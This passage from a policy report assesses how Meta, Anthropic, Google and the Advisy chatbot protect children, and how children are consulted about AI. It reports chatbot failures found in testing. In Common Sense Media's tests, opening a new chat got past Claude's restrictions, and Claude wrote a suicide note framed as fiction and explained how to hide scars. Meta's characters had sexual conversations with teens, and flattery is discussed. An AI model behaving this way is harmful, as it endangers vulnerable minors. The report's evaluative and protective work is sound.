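The attorneys general in the Particle.news report then wrote to 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, warning that they would hold the companies accountable for products that harm children. Meta promised to update its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to avoid sexual conversations with minors, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.

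#### The changes since

That October, Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced a fuller set of rules in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025). Teenagers could talk only to a limited group of characters, about subjects such as education, sports and hobbies but not romance. Parents would be able to block some or all characters, see which topics their teenager discussed, and limit total time in an app to as little as 15 minutes a day. Meta also said it would apply these rules to users who claimed to be adults but whom its AI identified as likely teenagers.

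Meta's content rules for its chatbots draw on film ratings for ages 13 and over: the chatbots should not say anything that would feel out of place in such a film. Film is a poor model for a chatbot. Raters can watch a whole film before any child sees it, but a chatbot produces new text for every user. A child is also a participant in a romantic chat, not a viewer of someone else's romance. In April 2026, after an agreement with the MPA, the American film industry body whose ratings it had cited, Meta added a note that the MPA had not endorsed its settings and that "there are lots of differences between social media and movies".

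Meta never applied most of the parental controls to the characters. On 23 January 2026, in an update to its October post, it announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its existing characters worldwide until a new version was ready. The pause also covered people who said they were adults but whom Meta suspected of being teenagers. Teenagers could still use the assistant. Fortune (2026) reported that the announcement came days before a trial in New Mexico over claims that Meta's platforms had exposed children to sexual exploitation. Meta gave no date for the new characters and said they would keep to topics like sports and education.

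Since then the company has concentrated on parents:

- In July 2026 Meta said it would alert them if a teenager's AI chats suggested a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026).
- In October it extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, reports that parents see the topics their children ask about but not the conversations.
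- The list of topics goes back seven days and the feature is available worldwide, according to CoRRiENTE's *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に* (2026), a Japanese news report.

As of late 2026, no announcement cited here has ended the pause on characters or set an end date for it.

On 26 August 2026 Meta settled with 52 attorneys general over claims that its social media platforms are addictive and harm children. In *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, Whitford and Miller (2026) expect chatbot companies to face similar legal pressure, and quote Colorado's attorney general calling chatbots "a comparable concern".

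#### Which rights the pause serves

Meta's pause is easy to defend. It protects teenagers from a product that Meta had allowed, in writing, to flirt with them. It also restricts them less than Character.AI's rule does, because they keep a general assistant and lose only characters that Meta had already limited to a few safe subjects.

Meta's explanation is harder to defend, because it lacks the transparency that General comment No. 25 asks for. Meta told the public that it was building "an even better experience". A 15-year-old who read that would not learn there had been a safety problem. If a character had already talked to her in an unsafe way, she might need to know that.

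The topic list for parents involves a trade-off between Article 5 and Article 16, and the balance depends on how the labels are worded. "Health" reveals very little, but "contraception" or "sexuality" could reveal as much as the conversation would to a parent who may react badly. Meta could reduce the risk by using broad labels for older teenagers and by showing teenagers exactly what their parents see.

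### How well written rules predict behaviour

Staff turn the rules into training examples, instructions and filters, all of which work imperfectly, so a language model can break a rule its company has set. Anthropic's rule is that Claude should respond to suicidal users with care and direct them to human help. The table shows how often three models responded appropriately in the company's own tests from December 2025.

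| Model | Single messages with a clear risk | Longer conversations | Taking over an older model's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 (older) | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

On single messages the older model does almost as well as its successors, but in longer conversations it is 30 points behind Opus 4.5. Teenagers who confide in a chatbot tend to do so over many messages, so a regulator who saw only the single-message results could wrongly conclude that the rule was nearly always followed. Even if Claude responded appropriately in 86 per cent of longer conversations, a user who had five of them would have a 53 per cent chance of at least one poor response, assuming the conversations were independent. That is a pessimistic estimate for ordinary use, since Anthropic's test scenarios include difficult ones. The company ran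 the tests without the instructions that Claude receives in the app, published no separate results for minors, and has since released newer models.

Rules can also compete. Anthropic wants Claude to be warm but not to flatter. When researchers gave the models older conversations that might have turned flattering, Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10 per cent and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37 per cent, though some conversations may not have needed correcting. Anthropic attributes the difference to Haiku's training, which emphasised pushing back, sometimes so much that users could find it excessive. Haiku's tendency to push back would be better for a child who needs to hear that running away tonight is a bad idea.

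#### Independent tests of Claude and Gemini

Common Sense Media tested Claude using accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds. In several respects, Claude behaved as Anthropic intends. It offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm and kept to its position when they pushed back. When one tester called Claude a close friend, it explained why it could not be one and asked about the people in the tester's life.

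The age rule did much worse. Claude often asked for the user's age before discussing sensitive subjects, but not consistently, and it did not carry its conclusions about age into a new chat. It treated testers who dodged the question more cautiously, as probable teenagers, but never turned a tester away, even with substantial evidence that the user was a minor. Anthropic had announced three months earlier that it would flag and disable such accounts. Its May 2026 system came after the tests and may work better.

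Opening a new chat also removed safety restrictions. After Claude refused to give information about harmful substances to a tester who had shared signs of suicidal thoughts, the tester could get it in a new chat. Claude also wrote a realistic suicide note when the request was presented as fiction. When asked how to hide scars, it explained how before asking whether they came from self-harm. Anthropic's written policy forbids helping people hide self-harm from others, and this answer came close to doing that.

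The independent evidence on Gemini is briefer. Common Sense Media's *Gemini Under 13* finds that the extra filters avoid some harmful content, but that Gemini still shares material younger children are not ready for. Google makes a similar admission. The report advises parents who allow Gemini to do so in moderation and always with direct supervision, which rules out using it to keep a child occupied while the parent does something else.

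#### Permission predicts better than prohibition

Meta's case differs because its chatbots' behaviour matched its rules. The document permitted romantic talk with minors, and journalists reported that Meta's characters had sexual conversations with teenagers. When a company's rules allow a harmful reply, nobody trains the model to avoid it or builds a filter to catch it, so the model will eventually produce it. Whether a forbidden reply gets through depends on how good the training and filters are.

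A policy that permits harm is therefore strong evidence against a product, even without testing, but a policy that prohibits harm is only weak evidence in the product's favor. Checking whether the prohibition works requires tests in long conversations, across several chats and with accounts that behave like teenagers. The evidence described here includes no such test of Meta's rules since October 2025, so their effect remains unknown.

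Meta's internal rules were also more revealing than its public ones. A regulator with the power to demand a company's training guidelines, as the ICO demanded Snap's risk assessments, could have found the passages on minors in Meta's guidelines before a journalist did.

### The six questions applied to all three

| Question | Claude (adults only) | Gemini (under 13, through parents) | Meta's AI characters |
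|---|---|---|---|
| All rights considered? | Safety, yes. Anthropic leaves children's information and learning to other developers | Learning, safety and some privacy. No sign of Article 12 | No. The internal rules conflicted with Article 34 |
| Before launch? | Not shown. Anthropic was still adding age checks in 2026 | Partly. Parental permission was in the original plan | No. The main changes followed the leak |
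| Children consulted? | No evidence | No evidence | Meta cites parents' feedback, not teenagers' |
| Results published? | Tests on suicide and flattery, with none for minors | No figures on how often the filters fail | No. The public learned of the rules from Reuters |
| Least restrictive measure? | Not for older teenagers, though they may use other companies' products built on Claude | Largely, where Google offers it. Supervised children in Britain and most of Europe get nothing | The pause is narrow, but it has no end date |
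| Remedy open to the child? | Appeals and age checks restore accounts only to adults | A child or parent can report a bad answer | Parents get controls. Meta's announcement of them gives teenagers no way to complain |

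## Advisy: a chatbot built by a child rights organisation

Most of the companies above added protections for children after their chatbots were in use. Child Rights Connect, a Geneva-based network, built its chatbot, Advisy, for children from the start. Advisy is for child human rights defenders, meaning under-18s who campaign on issues such as the environment, education or armed conflict. It gives information, and the network took steps to stop it from becoming a companion.

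Child Rights Connect's *Advisy Risk Assessment & Mitigation* (2026) reports that the network's website holds a large collection of child-friendly material, but that specific answers are hard to find there. Advisy answers typed questions using that collection and material from other organisations that protect activists. A consultant built it on Chatbase, a commercial platform for making chatbots, using a ChatGPT language model. The assessment, which the network finished on 22 July 2026, lists 25 risks and measures against each.

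The idea for Advisy drew on a survey of 139 children from 20 countries, reported in Child Rights Connect's *Digital Protection of Child Human Rights Defenders* (2026). Of these children, 55 per cent reported at least one digital security incident, such as a hacked account or a fake profile in their name. One had gone into exile after a smear campaign. Most respondents had links to the Child Rights Connect network, so the figures are not representative of child activists in general.

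### The design and what it costs

| Choice | Danger it reduces | What the child gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No account or login | A user record that police could find | Access to earlier answers |
| No memory between sessions | A profile of her, and attachment | Continuity |
| A closed set of sources | Invented organisations and laws | Answers on anything outside the collection |
| No companion features | Emotional dependence | Some comfort when she is isolated |
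| Quick-close button and time-out | Someone nearby reading her screen | Occasionally, an unfinished answer |
| Staff review, then deletion | Bad answers that nobody notices, and a long archive | Some privacy, since an adult reads what she wrote |

Instructing Advisy to use only a closed set of sources can make invented information rarer but cannot rule it out, because any language model uses its general training to compose a sentence. In the assessment, however, the network states that Advisy cannot generate information from that training. Staff seem to know of the risk, since the checklist in Child Rights Connect's *Monitoring and Review Framework of the Advisy Chatbot* (2026) includes looking for answers that mention organisations outside the collection.

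Advisy does not check users' ages. This works because the network designed its only version for users in danger, so an adult who uses it gets the same cautious answers and loses nothing. An age check would also create a record that a hostile government would want. However, the single version gives a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old the same answers, which fits poorly with the idea of evolving capacities. The network's plain-language rule helps the younger child more than the older one.

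### Dependence in isolated children

Child Rights Connect points out that young activists are often isolated because their activism brings pressure from family, community or the authorities, and that this isolation is unlikely to end soon, whereas many lonely teenagers find friends in time. A patient, nonjudgmental chatbot could provide the company these activists lack. UNICEF's rule forbids intentionally creating dependence, but the network warns that dependence can develop without that intent.

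Advisy therefore does not act as a friend, and it tells users that it is a chatbot before they start. The network trained it to detect when a child says she prefers it to people and to steer her towards human contact. According to the assessment, contact with other activists also matters for safety, because experienced defenders can warn a child about dangers that a chatbot has no information about.

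The measures against dependence also make dependence harder to detect. Because Advisy has no accounts or memory, staff cannot tell whether forty evening conversations came from forty children or from one. They can notice when a child treats Advisy as a confidant in a single conversation, but not when a habit builds up over months. The girl who mentions once a week that she feels hopeless presents the same problem. Anonymity is the better choice for children whom a government may be watching, but in choosing it the network has accepted that it will miss such patterns.

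Advisy also appears as a seagull, which the assessment does not discuss. Jayathilake and Ma found that non-human characters encourage children to treat a chatbot as a person. This effect is probably small in a tool that does not chat, but it would be easy to test by giving some users a version without the seagull.

### When the trusted adult is the danger

Guidance for children in trouble usually includes telling an adult, which is good advice for most of them. A UN (2024) safeguarding leaflet suggests a relative, guardian or teacher. Child Helpline International (2026) tells young people to check sensitive advice from AI with teachers, parents, caregivers or a helpline.

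The network's counter-example is a child who is being followed by plainclothes police. A chatbot that offers her tips on managing anxiety has misunderstood her. Sending her to a trusted adult may put her at greater risk if that adult is also under threat or is cooperating with the police. The network therefore trained Advisy never to suggest trusted adults first where a child may face persecution. Instead, it acknowledges what she has said, gives her an email address at Child Rights Connect and reminds her about digital security. It does this even when it is unsure, because the network reasons that unnecessary safety advice does far less harm than missing advice.

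The survey, however, seems to suggest that most of these children could turn to their parents. Of the children who responded, 92 per cent said their parents supported their activism, 5 per cent said they did not, and 3 per cent said their parents did not know. A supportive parent at home can act faster than an office in Geneva. But the sample probably overstates support, because Child Rights Connect's *Child Safeguarding Policy and Procedure* (2021) requires a parent's signed consent before a child joins the network's activities, so children with hostile parents are less likely to have links to it. The question was also about support for activism, and a parent who supports a campaign may still be unsafe to confide in.

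A better rule would have Advisy ask the child whether there is an adult not involved in the threat whom she would feel safe telling. Most children could still choose a parent, but the rule wouldn't assume that every child can, and the child knows whom she can safely tell better than the network does.

The assessment does not cover the privacy risk of the email address. Advisy protects children by keeping them anonymous, but an email usually carries a traceable name or address and leaves a copy in the child's sent folder. Advisy directs the children in most danger to this address. An anonymous web form would avoid much of this risk, and the network already has one for safeguarding concerns, according to its child-friendly policy (Child Rights Connect, 2021).

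### Accurate information that could lead to arrest

Suppose a 16-year-old asks whether she may hold a sit-in outside a ministry. Article 15 of the Convention protects peaceful assembly, so a truthful answer would start with yes, but in some countries the police would arrest her anyway. A UN report to the Human Rights Council describes growing repression of child rights defenders in many countries.

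Child Rights Connect separates this danger from two related ones: Advisy may present one country's law as if it applied everywhere, and a child may act on a wrong answer. Better sources reduce those two dangers but do not help when the answer is right and the police ignore the law.

Whenever Advisy discusses rights, it warns the child that laws differ and that she should check with a local human rights organisation or legal adviser before acting. It explains the gap between rights on paper and in practice, declines to give legal advice on particular countries, and slows the conversation down when a child is planning something. It also avoids asking where she is.

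Refusing to discuss protest would be safer for the network, but it would deny children information they have a right to under Articles 13 and 17, and they would look for it from less careful sources. Not asking the 16-year-old about her country is more debatable. The network argues that knowing the country adds risk without improving the answer, but that is true only because its collection leaves out national law. Advisy cannot tell her what happened to the last people who sat down outside that ministry, which is what she most needs to know.

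Keeping such notes accurate for every country would take a huge amount of work, and outdated notes could be worse than none. An easier step would be a public list of vetted local organisations, sorted by country, which she could open without telling the chatbot anything. In the assessment, the network acknowledges that some places have no safe local organisation, and the list would have to show where this is the case.

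The warning's effect on children's behaviour is unknown. It appears on every answer about rights, whether the child lives in Dublin or in a police state, so children may stop reading it.

### Who holds the conversations

Child Rights Connect depends on two American companies for a tool that must protect confidential information. Chatbase's *Terms of Service* describe a product for customer support, sales and user engagement, supplied "as is". Its *Privacy Statement* says customers' data is stored on servers in the United States and may be disclosed under a subpoena, though Chatbase says it has never received a government request for information. Chatbase also says it does not knowingly seek or receive information from children, even though Advisy is a service for children.

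The network reassures users that it cannot see their IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. Chatbase may still have them, and a court order for them would go to Chatbase.

It is unclear how long the conversations are stored. The network gives 30 days under one risk in the assessment and three weeks under two others. The monitoring framework supports the shorter period, since staff review the logs every three weeks and then delete them. But Chatbase promises to remove customer data, including backups, within 30 days of a written request. If deleting a log in the dashboard counts as such a request, a copy could remain for 51 days.

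OpenAI, which supplies the model, may also keep a copy of the conversation. By default, it stores prompts and replies sent through its API for up to 30 days to detect abuse, though it exempts some approved customers. The assessment does not establish whether Chatbase is one of them. It states that Advisy shares no information with "ChatGPT itself", which a child could easily take to mean that OpenAI never receives her words, but its entry on suppliers warns that OpenAI may process them.

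A few extra days matter little to most users, but they matter to a child whose friend was arrested last week. The network's own standard requires the opening message to describe accurately what happens to the data, which it cannot do until the documents are consistent.

For a child in a repressive country, spyware on her phone is probably a greater danger than data stored on a server in Virginia. The network tells users that no chatbot design can protect them from spyware and directs them to specialist help.

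### Nobody is watching

If a child writes that the police are at the door, Advisy can reply, but nobody at Child Rights Connect receives an alert. Staff will see the message at the next review, which is up to 21 days later and about 10 days later on average. Finding it triggers the safeguarding procedure, but the reviewers must not try to identify the child, and they know little more than the country and time of the message. They probably cannot help that child, though they can correct the chatbot for future users.

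The network's guide for children explains that Advisy cannot call for help, and the framework requires staff to monitor the email address and send automatic replies stating how long an answer will take.

With a live alert, a trained adult could join the conversation while she was still typing, without knowing who she was. That would require staff at all hours in dozens of languages, and adults would be reading along as children wrote. Launching without live alerts is defensible for an information service, because most of these children would otherwise use a search engine, which would not alert anyone either. It would be much harder to defend for a product that invites children to confide.

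### Were children consulted?

The assessment records no child's opinion of the risks, though the network mentions getting advice from member organisations and partners, for instance on where to refer children.

Child Rights Connect's *A chatbot informed by children's experiences* provides some of the missing information. Since 2024, two successive groups of child advisers have worked on Advisy with the consultant, who changed it during their meetings in response to their comments. The children chose the seagull, the name, the colours and the opening message. They also tested the chatbot's limits in several languages, for example by asking it how to bake a cake.

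That is more than any company in the earlier sections has shown. But the children's recorded influence is on Advisy's appearance and scope. There is no record that they influenced the decisions about trusted adults, log reviews or the email address, and those are the questions on which a young activist knows things that a safeguarding officer does not.

### How a full assessment would differ

The document is an annex to the network's child protection policy and covers what could go wrong. A child rights impact assessment would also cover what the tool does for children, which rights it serves and what they would lose without it. The framework allows staff to suspend Advisy, or a single language, when they find a problem. A list of risks does not show what a child loses when staff suspend the only version in her language.

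The assessment does not compare the chatbot with alternatives, as a full assessment would. The original problem was that children could not find things on a website. A better search page might have solved much of that without recording any conversations, though it might fail children who do not know the right words.

It also doesn't rate the risks. It lists an invented helpline and an attachment to the chatbot as equal entries, although the network describes the lack of a safe route for reporting persecution as among the most severe risks. It doesn't explain why Advisy needs no consent form when other activities do. A signed form would identify the child and exclude anyone whose parents disapprove. That is a good reason not to require one, but a full assessment would have to state it.

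Three of the 25 risks in the safeguarding document concern fairness, because the children in most danger have the worst internet connections, the least support in their languages and the most to fear from being seen using Advisy. The network concludes that no single measure can fix this, and proposes offering the same material offline through its members.

### What a companion company could copy

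Some of Advisy's measures would suit a commercial companion app with little change. When Chatbase or the model changes, staff retest crisis replies, warnings and key languages, and suspend the chatbot if they have reason to think it has become unsafe. The company behind a companion app could do the same before moving teenagers to a new model. It could also offer a quick-close button, delete old conversations and stop assuming that it is safe to alert every parent.

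A chatbot company with millions of users could not adopt staff review unchanged. People can read the logs of a small service, but the company would have to sample its logs or rely on software, and its users' conversations are far more intimate.

Advisy's closed sources and ban on companionship cannot transfer to companion and role-play chatbots either, because they would remove what those products offer. A chatbot limited to a fixed knowledge base could not make up a story. Advisy can do without age checks only because of these limits. A service that offers adults sexual or violent role-play has to know which users are children or drop that content for everyone.

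The main difference between Advisy and commercial companion chatbots is financial. Advisy succeeds when a child gets her answer and leaves, so the network loses no money by reminding her to talk to other people, whereas a companion company would lose some revenue. Advisy therefore shows that a chatbot can be designed to discourage attachment, but not that a company would keep such a design once usage fell.

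Child Rights Connect published a list that includes its own unclear duty of care towards a child who is harmed after following Advisy's advice. This weakens the liability excuse that companies gave BSR for not publishing.

### The six questions applied to Advisy

1. **Were all rights considered?** More than by any company here, including privacy, information, safety and non-discrimination. The network did not assess benefits or children's evolving capacities.
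2. **Before launch?** Partly. Advisers were testing Advisy during development, and the network reviewed Chatbase's terms before launch. The published assessment still contains unfinished items, such as a check-in during long sessions that staff should "consider", although the network's website says that all the measures are in place.
3. **With children consulted?** Yes on the design, through the survey and the advisers. There is no record of it on the risks.
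4. **With results published?** Yes, both the assessment and the monitoring plan. The framework has staff document what their reviews find but does not commit them to publishing it.
5. **With the least restrictive measure chosen?** Largely. Any child can use Advisy without proving who she is, and it warns her about protest without refusing to discuss it. The network did not compare it with a search page.
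6. **With a remedy open to the child?** In part. She can flag an answer, write to the network or report a concern anonymously. She has no claim under the contract with Chatbase, whose terms exclude third parties, and if she never makes contact, nobody can find her to put things right.

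## Consulting children about AI: what they said and what it changed

Young advisers influenced Advisy's appearance and scope but, judging from the record, not its safety rules. Whether this satisfies Article 12 depends on what the duty to give children's views due weight requires.

### Lundy's four elements

Laura Lundy, a professor of children's rights at Queen's University Belfast, designed the model that most organisations use to put Article 12 into practice. In the Child Friendly Governance interview *Laura Lundy on child participation with a purpose*, she says she once doubted that participation mattered much. She changed her mind when she saw research for Northern Ireland's new children's commissioner. It showed that children felt nobody listened to them in any part of their lives, but the adults around them disagreed.

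Lundy's 2007 article "'Voice' is not enough" divided Article 12 into four elements. The European Commission's *The Lundy model of child participation* (2022) explains that they follow a chronological order, and Ireland's government based a checklist on them. The right-hand column below applies the elements to a decision discussed earlier, whether a chatbot should remember what teenagers tell it.

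| Element | What adults have to provide | For a company deciding on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Space | A safe and inclusive chance to express a view | Sessions with lonely teenagers and some who have quit the app, as well as keen users |
| Voice | Information and support to form and express it | A demonstration of what the app would store, and a choice between talking, writing and drawing |
| Audience | A listener with the responsibility to act | The manager who sets the default is in the room |
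| Influence | Action on the views where appropriate | The default changes, or the company tells the teenagers why it did not |

Children can have influence without getting their way. A company can reject a request shared by every teenager it consulted, provided that it took the request seriously and explains why it refused. The teenagers may then return with a better proposal, and the process can start again.

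Lundy thinks adults are especially weak at this last stage. She wants feedback to be full, child-friendly and fast, with longer-term follow-up. She also wants adults to promise feedback before the consultation begins, which makes it harder for a company to withhold feedback if it dislikes the children's answers.

### What sixty teenagers told RIGHTS.AI

Digital Futures for Children, a research centre that the London School of Economics runs with the 5Rights Foundation, led a study called RIGHTS.AI. Between January and March 2025, researchers interviewed 15 teenagers in each of Brazil, India, Kenya and Thailand, all aged 13 to 17 and already using generative AI. They balanced each group by age, gender, family background and the AI tools the teenagers used, and sought consent from the teenagers and their parents. The interviewers worked from prepared topics but could follow up on whatever a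 teenager raised. The researchers then sorted the answers into themes.

The teenagers valued AI's help with schoolwork and languages, and its ideas for creative work. Some also used it for emotional support. They complained of wrong answers, biased or harmful content, and confusion about how to use AI responsibly. According to LSE's *Children and young people across the world call for safer, fairer AI* (2025), most used free versions, which have weaker safeguards and collect a lot of data. Few had any guidance from adults, and many did not know they had rights to privacy, safety or a say in decisions about technology.

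Children asked for better language support, privacy controls and more reliable information about risks. The companies' safety rules described earlier barely address language support. Media and Learning's *RIGHTS.AI research project* reports that teenagers in Thailand noticed worse answers when they did not write in English. Kruakae Pothong, who led the Thai research, argues that this undermines their rights to education and non-discrimination. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the gap may have narrowed. But if a chatbot is still worse in Thai, its replies to a suicidal teenager writing in Thai may be worse too, and tests in English would not reveal this.

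*Children's rights in the age of generative AI* (Stoilova, Livingstone and Atabey, 2025) brings together the four country studies. LSE quotes its conclusion that cost, connectivity and digital skills strongly shape these children's experiences, and that children are often aware of linguistic, cultural and racial bias.

Two of the teenagers took different views of responsibility. Jamai, 17, from Kenya, described parents, government and developers as a triangle in which each has duties. Manisha, 16, from India, thought people trusted companies with so much, including intimate photos, that "we've already crossed that barrier now". If a company asked her whether she minded it storing her chats, she might say no because she has given up on privacy, and the company might record that as consent.

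Sixty interviews can show what kinds of problems exist but not how common they are. The study left out children under 13 and those who do not use AI. Because parents had to consent, it probably also missed teenagers who hide their AI use at home, who may rely on it most.

### What UNICEF and the 5Rights coalition heard

UNICEF drew on a study with children and caregivers in twelve countries for its Guidance 3.0. It separately consulted 10- to 17-year-olds in Brazil, India, Malaysia, Sierra Leone, Spain, Uganda and the United States about children's best interests online. *Children's perspectives on their best interests and AI* (Özkul and Vosloo, 2025) reports that AI came up in all seven countries, although it was not a particular focus.

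Some of the children knew a lot about the risks. A Malaysian teenager said that ChatGPT helps people who know nothing about a subject, but that "in the long-run they steal our data". Özkul and Vosloo conclude that AI should not make children trade privacy for learning. A younger child in Sierra Leone believed that "you can tell it confidential information and it won't tell anyone at all". That child could not give a useful opinion on how long a company should keep chats until somebody corrected the mistake, which is why Lundy counts information as part of voice.

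Before UNICEF published the full report, 30 young people analysed the findings and wrote their own recommendations, which became UNICEF's *From Children's Voices to Action*. UNICEF had also taken the preliminary findings to 23 experts, according to UNICEF Innocenti's *Children's Best Interests in Digital Policy and Practice* (2026).

*Me & AI* (2026) is the largest of these consultations for which numbers are available. The 5Rights Foundation produced it with UN bodies and other groups for the UN's July 2026 meeting on AI governance. Its survey reached 1,128 children aged 10 to 17 in 49 countries. Thirteen young advisers suggested questions, interpreted the answers and developed the recommendations.

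| Question | Most common answers | Less common answers |
|---|---|---|
| What worries you most about AI? | Fake information (68%), losing critical thinking skills (42%) | Manipulation (22%), unsafe or frightening experiences (21%) |
| What should AI never be allowed to do? | Create fake images or videos of people (60%) | Be used without telling children (40%) |
| What should AI never replace? | Family time (69%), teachers (66%), friendships (61%) | Doctors and therapists (41%) |
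| Who should make sure AI is safe for children? | The companies that build it (50%), parents and families (41%) | Children themselves (22%) |

In the same survey, 53 per cent of children wanted to ban AI designed to manipulate them or get them addicted, though only 22 per cent named manipulation among their main worries. One adviser, Maria from Portugal, compared a chatbot to "a little mirror that will always tell you what you want".

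To protect privacy, the organisers made every question multiple choice and collected nothing that could identify a child. They also directed children to local helplines. These precautions were sensible, but the multiple-choice format limited what children could say. A child whose worry was not listed, such as poor answers in languages other than English, could tick "other" but not explain it. The survey also averaged 23 children per country, too few to compare countries. 5Rights is a campaigning organisation and asked children about risks, so it was likely to hear about risks, though the children chose fake information over addictive design, which features heavily in its campaigns.

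### Where children and adults want different things

*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports how adults judged young people's real chatbot conversations. Eleven people aged 13 to 21 donated 253 Character.AI chats, with parental consent where needed. In the main study, eight American parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology read extracts and said what worried them. Nobody asked the young people what they thought of the chats, so children's views for comparison have to come from other sources.

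The parents tended to react to single events, so one mention of self-harm or one flirtatious line could make them rate a whole conversation as high risk. The experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or hours of daily use. As a result, many parents wanted alerts about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters as well as crises, while the experts wanted to involve parents only in a crisis. One expert thought no teenager would willingly use a service that logged every conversation for parents.

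Children's own views on alerts are harder to establish. More than half of the children in *Me & AI* wanted better protection for their personal information, but the question was about AI in general and did not mention parents reading chats. The young advisers thought parents should ideally be the first people a child turns to after a bad experience. A child could agree and still dislike alerts, because they take away the choice of when to start the conversation. Yu and colleagues also cite a study of children's reviews of parental control apps, which found that 76 per cent of the reviews gave one star. People who leave reviews are often annoyed, so the share of unhappy children is probably lower.

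The parents also wanted chatbots to respect family values on sex, sexual identity and politics, and some wanted controls that each family could set. The children's priorities included no such request. Article 5 gives parents a guiding role, but a 16-year-old who asks whether it is normal to be attracted to girls has her own right to information. A control that let her parents decide the answer would give their guidance too much weight at her age.

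Adults and young people are closer in their views on role-play than the public debate suggests. Twelve adults in the study accepted some romantic role-play between chatbots and minors, within limits that depended on age, and six rejected it altogether. Both groups ruled out explicit sexual content. The twelve were more permissive than OpenAI, whose rules bar romantic talk with teenagers. They cared whether the teenager or the chatbot had steered the conversation towards romance, and Character.AI's young users also complained about chatbots doing this.

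Participants also disliked abrupt refusals, which they thought would frustrate teenagers or make them curious. One suggested a character should leave the scene for a reason that fits the story. The participants were adults guessing how teenagers would react, so a company could test that idea against a plain refusal with teenagers.

Some of these differences arose because the adults had just read intimate chats with companion characters, while the children were thinking of AI in general, including translation tools and games.

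### What worries companies about involving children

In July 2026 UNICEF brought together 27 experts, including representatives of 14 businesses, to discuss how to apply children's rights to AI. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) reports their views anonymously. They accepted that children's voices matter, but were unsure whether children should take part in testing at all, when to consult them and what safeguards they would need. Some asked whether a company could reduce the risk by consulting caregivers or using synthetic data, such as computer-generated conversations or users. Participants also said that testing before launch delays products and can create legal exposure. One asked who counts as a child, giving under-10s as an example; a company using that definition would not consult 15-year-olds.

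The worry about testing is reasonable if testing means showing children harmful material. But a company can find out whether a chatbot will give a 13-year-old instructions for self-harm by having an adult or a program use an account that looks like a 13-year-old's. Common Sense Media's testers worked this way.

Neither simulated teenagers nor parents can replace children in the rest of the work. A simulated teenager can produce a thousand attempts to get past a filter, but its responses about a memory setting come from the model's training data, not from any child the setting will affect. Parents can say what they want for their children, but Yu and colleagues' interviews suggest that consulting them would lead to more alerts. It would not show whether children would stop confiding once the alerts began.

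Only children can tell a company whether they understand a chatbot's warning, whether its refusal felt like a scolding, or why they came back to it after saying goodbye. A company can ask them about these things without showing them anything dangerous.

UNICEF advises companies to make engagement with children responsible, inclusive and meaningful. In the consultations above, for example, organisers used trained facilitators and ethics committees, obtained consent from both child and parent, and collected anonymous answers on sensitive subjects. A company without this experience can hire or partner with people who have it, as the 5Rights coalition did by bringing together organisations that already had young advisers.

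Companies may also have too little commercial reason to consult children. Pothong and Livingstone (2025), in *Global developers' insights into Child Rights by Design*, interviewed developers, mainly in the global South, and found that they paid only partial attention to children's rights, which are rarely a business priority. Governments rarely consult children either, according to an LSE analysis of more than 300 digital policies from 35 countries, cited in UNICEF's *Skills for an AI world*.

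### Did any company change a decision?

OpenAI has said the most about listening to teenagers. In July, its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) said the company works closely with them. In August, OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) reported that youth representatives had attended a meeting between the two organisations earlier that year. The organisations plan to bring teenagers together to discuss how they use AI and where support is failing them.

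These are early steps, and OpenAI has not named any decision that changed because of them. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* describes the company's standing advisory body, which consists of researchers and other experts. OpenAI had consulted many of them informally while it developed parental controls and the wording of the alerts to parents. It credits teachers and learning scientists with helping to design Study Mode, and the violence prevention company Moonshot with advising on notifications. Because OpenAI readily credits outsiders, its silence about teenagers' contributions suggests, but does not prove, that those contributions were small.

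Character.AI phased in its restriction on under-18s, cutting their chat time to two hours a day and then reducing it gradually. *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's policy changes to protect younger and vulnerable users* cites BBC News for the company's explanation that it acted on concerns from regulators, safety experts and parents. The explanation did not mention concerns from teenagers, whom the decision affected most. An emergency can justify acting before consulting, but the company could have used the weeks of reduced access to ask teenagers what they would lose and where they would go instead.

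Snap formed its teenage council after launching My AI, and the council covers digital life in general. Atabey and colleagues audited five AI tools and found that children's perspectives were largely excluded from the design, governance and evaluation of all five. Other AI companies may run youth councils or test products with teenagers, but among the products examined here, Advisy has the clearest record of children changing a chatbot.

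So far, children have mainly influenced documents. They shaped the survey and recommendations in *Me & AI*, and UNICEF published children's own analysis of its consultation. The benefit to children who use chatbots depends on whether companies and governments act on these documents, which are too recent for that to be clear.

### Objections to consulting children

One objection to consulting children is that they may ask for things that harm them. Some of Character.AI's young users wanted to switch off its filters, and a lonely teenager may well want a chatbot that remembers everything. In *Children's Right to Participation*, a set of replies to common excuses, Lundy (2025) writes that unrealistic requests are much rarer than adults expect, and that adults should let children ask and then explain honestly what is not possible. The *Me & AI* results support her first point, since 46 per cent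 of the children wanted countries and organisations to prevent dependency on AI.

Lundy also calls the choice between participation and protection a false one, because adults cannot keep children safe without hearing them, and children will not speak unless they feel safe. This is true of most design questions, but less so when a girl asks a company never to tell anyone that she plans to kill herself. The company should hear her reasons, since it may learn that her father is dangerous, but it may still have to tell someone.

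Another objection is that the children who take part are not typical, because they are often confident, connected and already interested in the subject. Lundy replies that few groups are representative, that the adults who raise the objection are not representative either, and that each child has a right to be heard anyway. The organisers of Northern Ireland's Youth Assembly opened membership to all children instead of copying an adult parliament.

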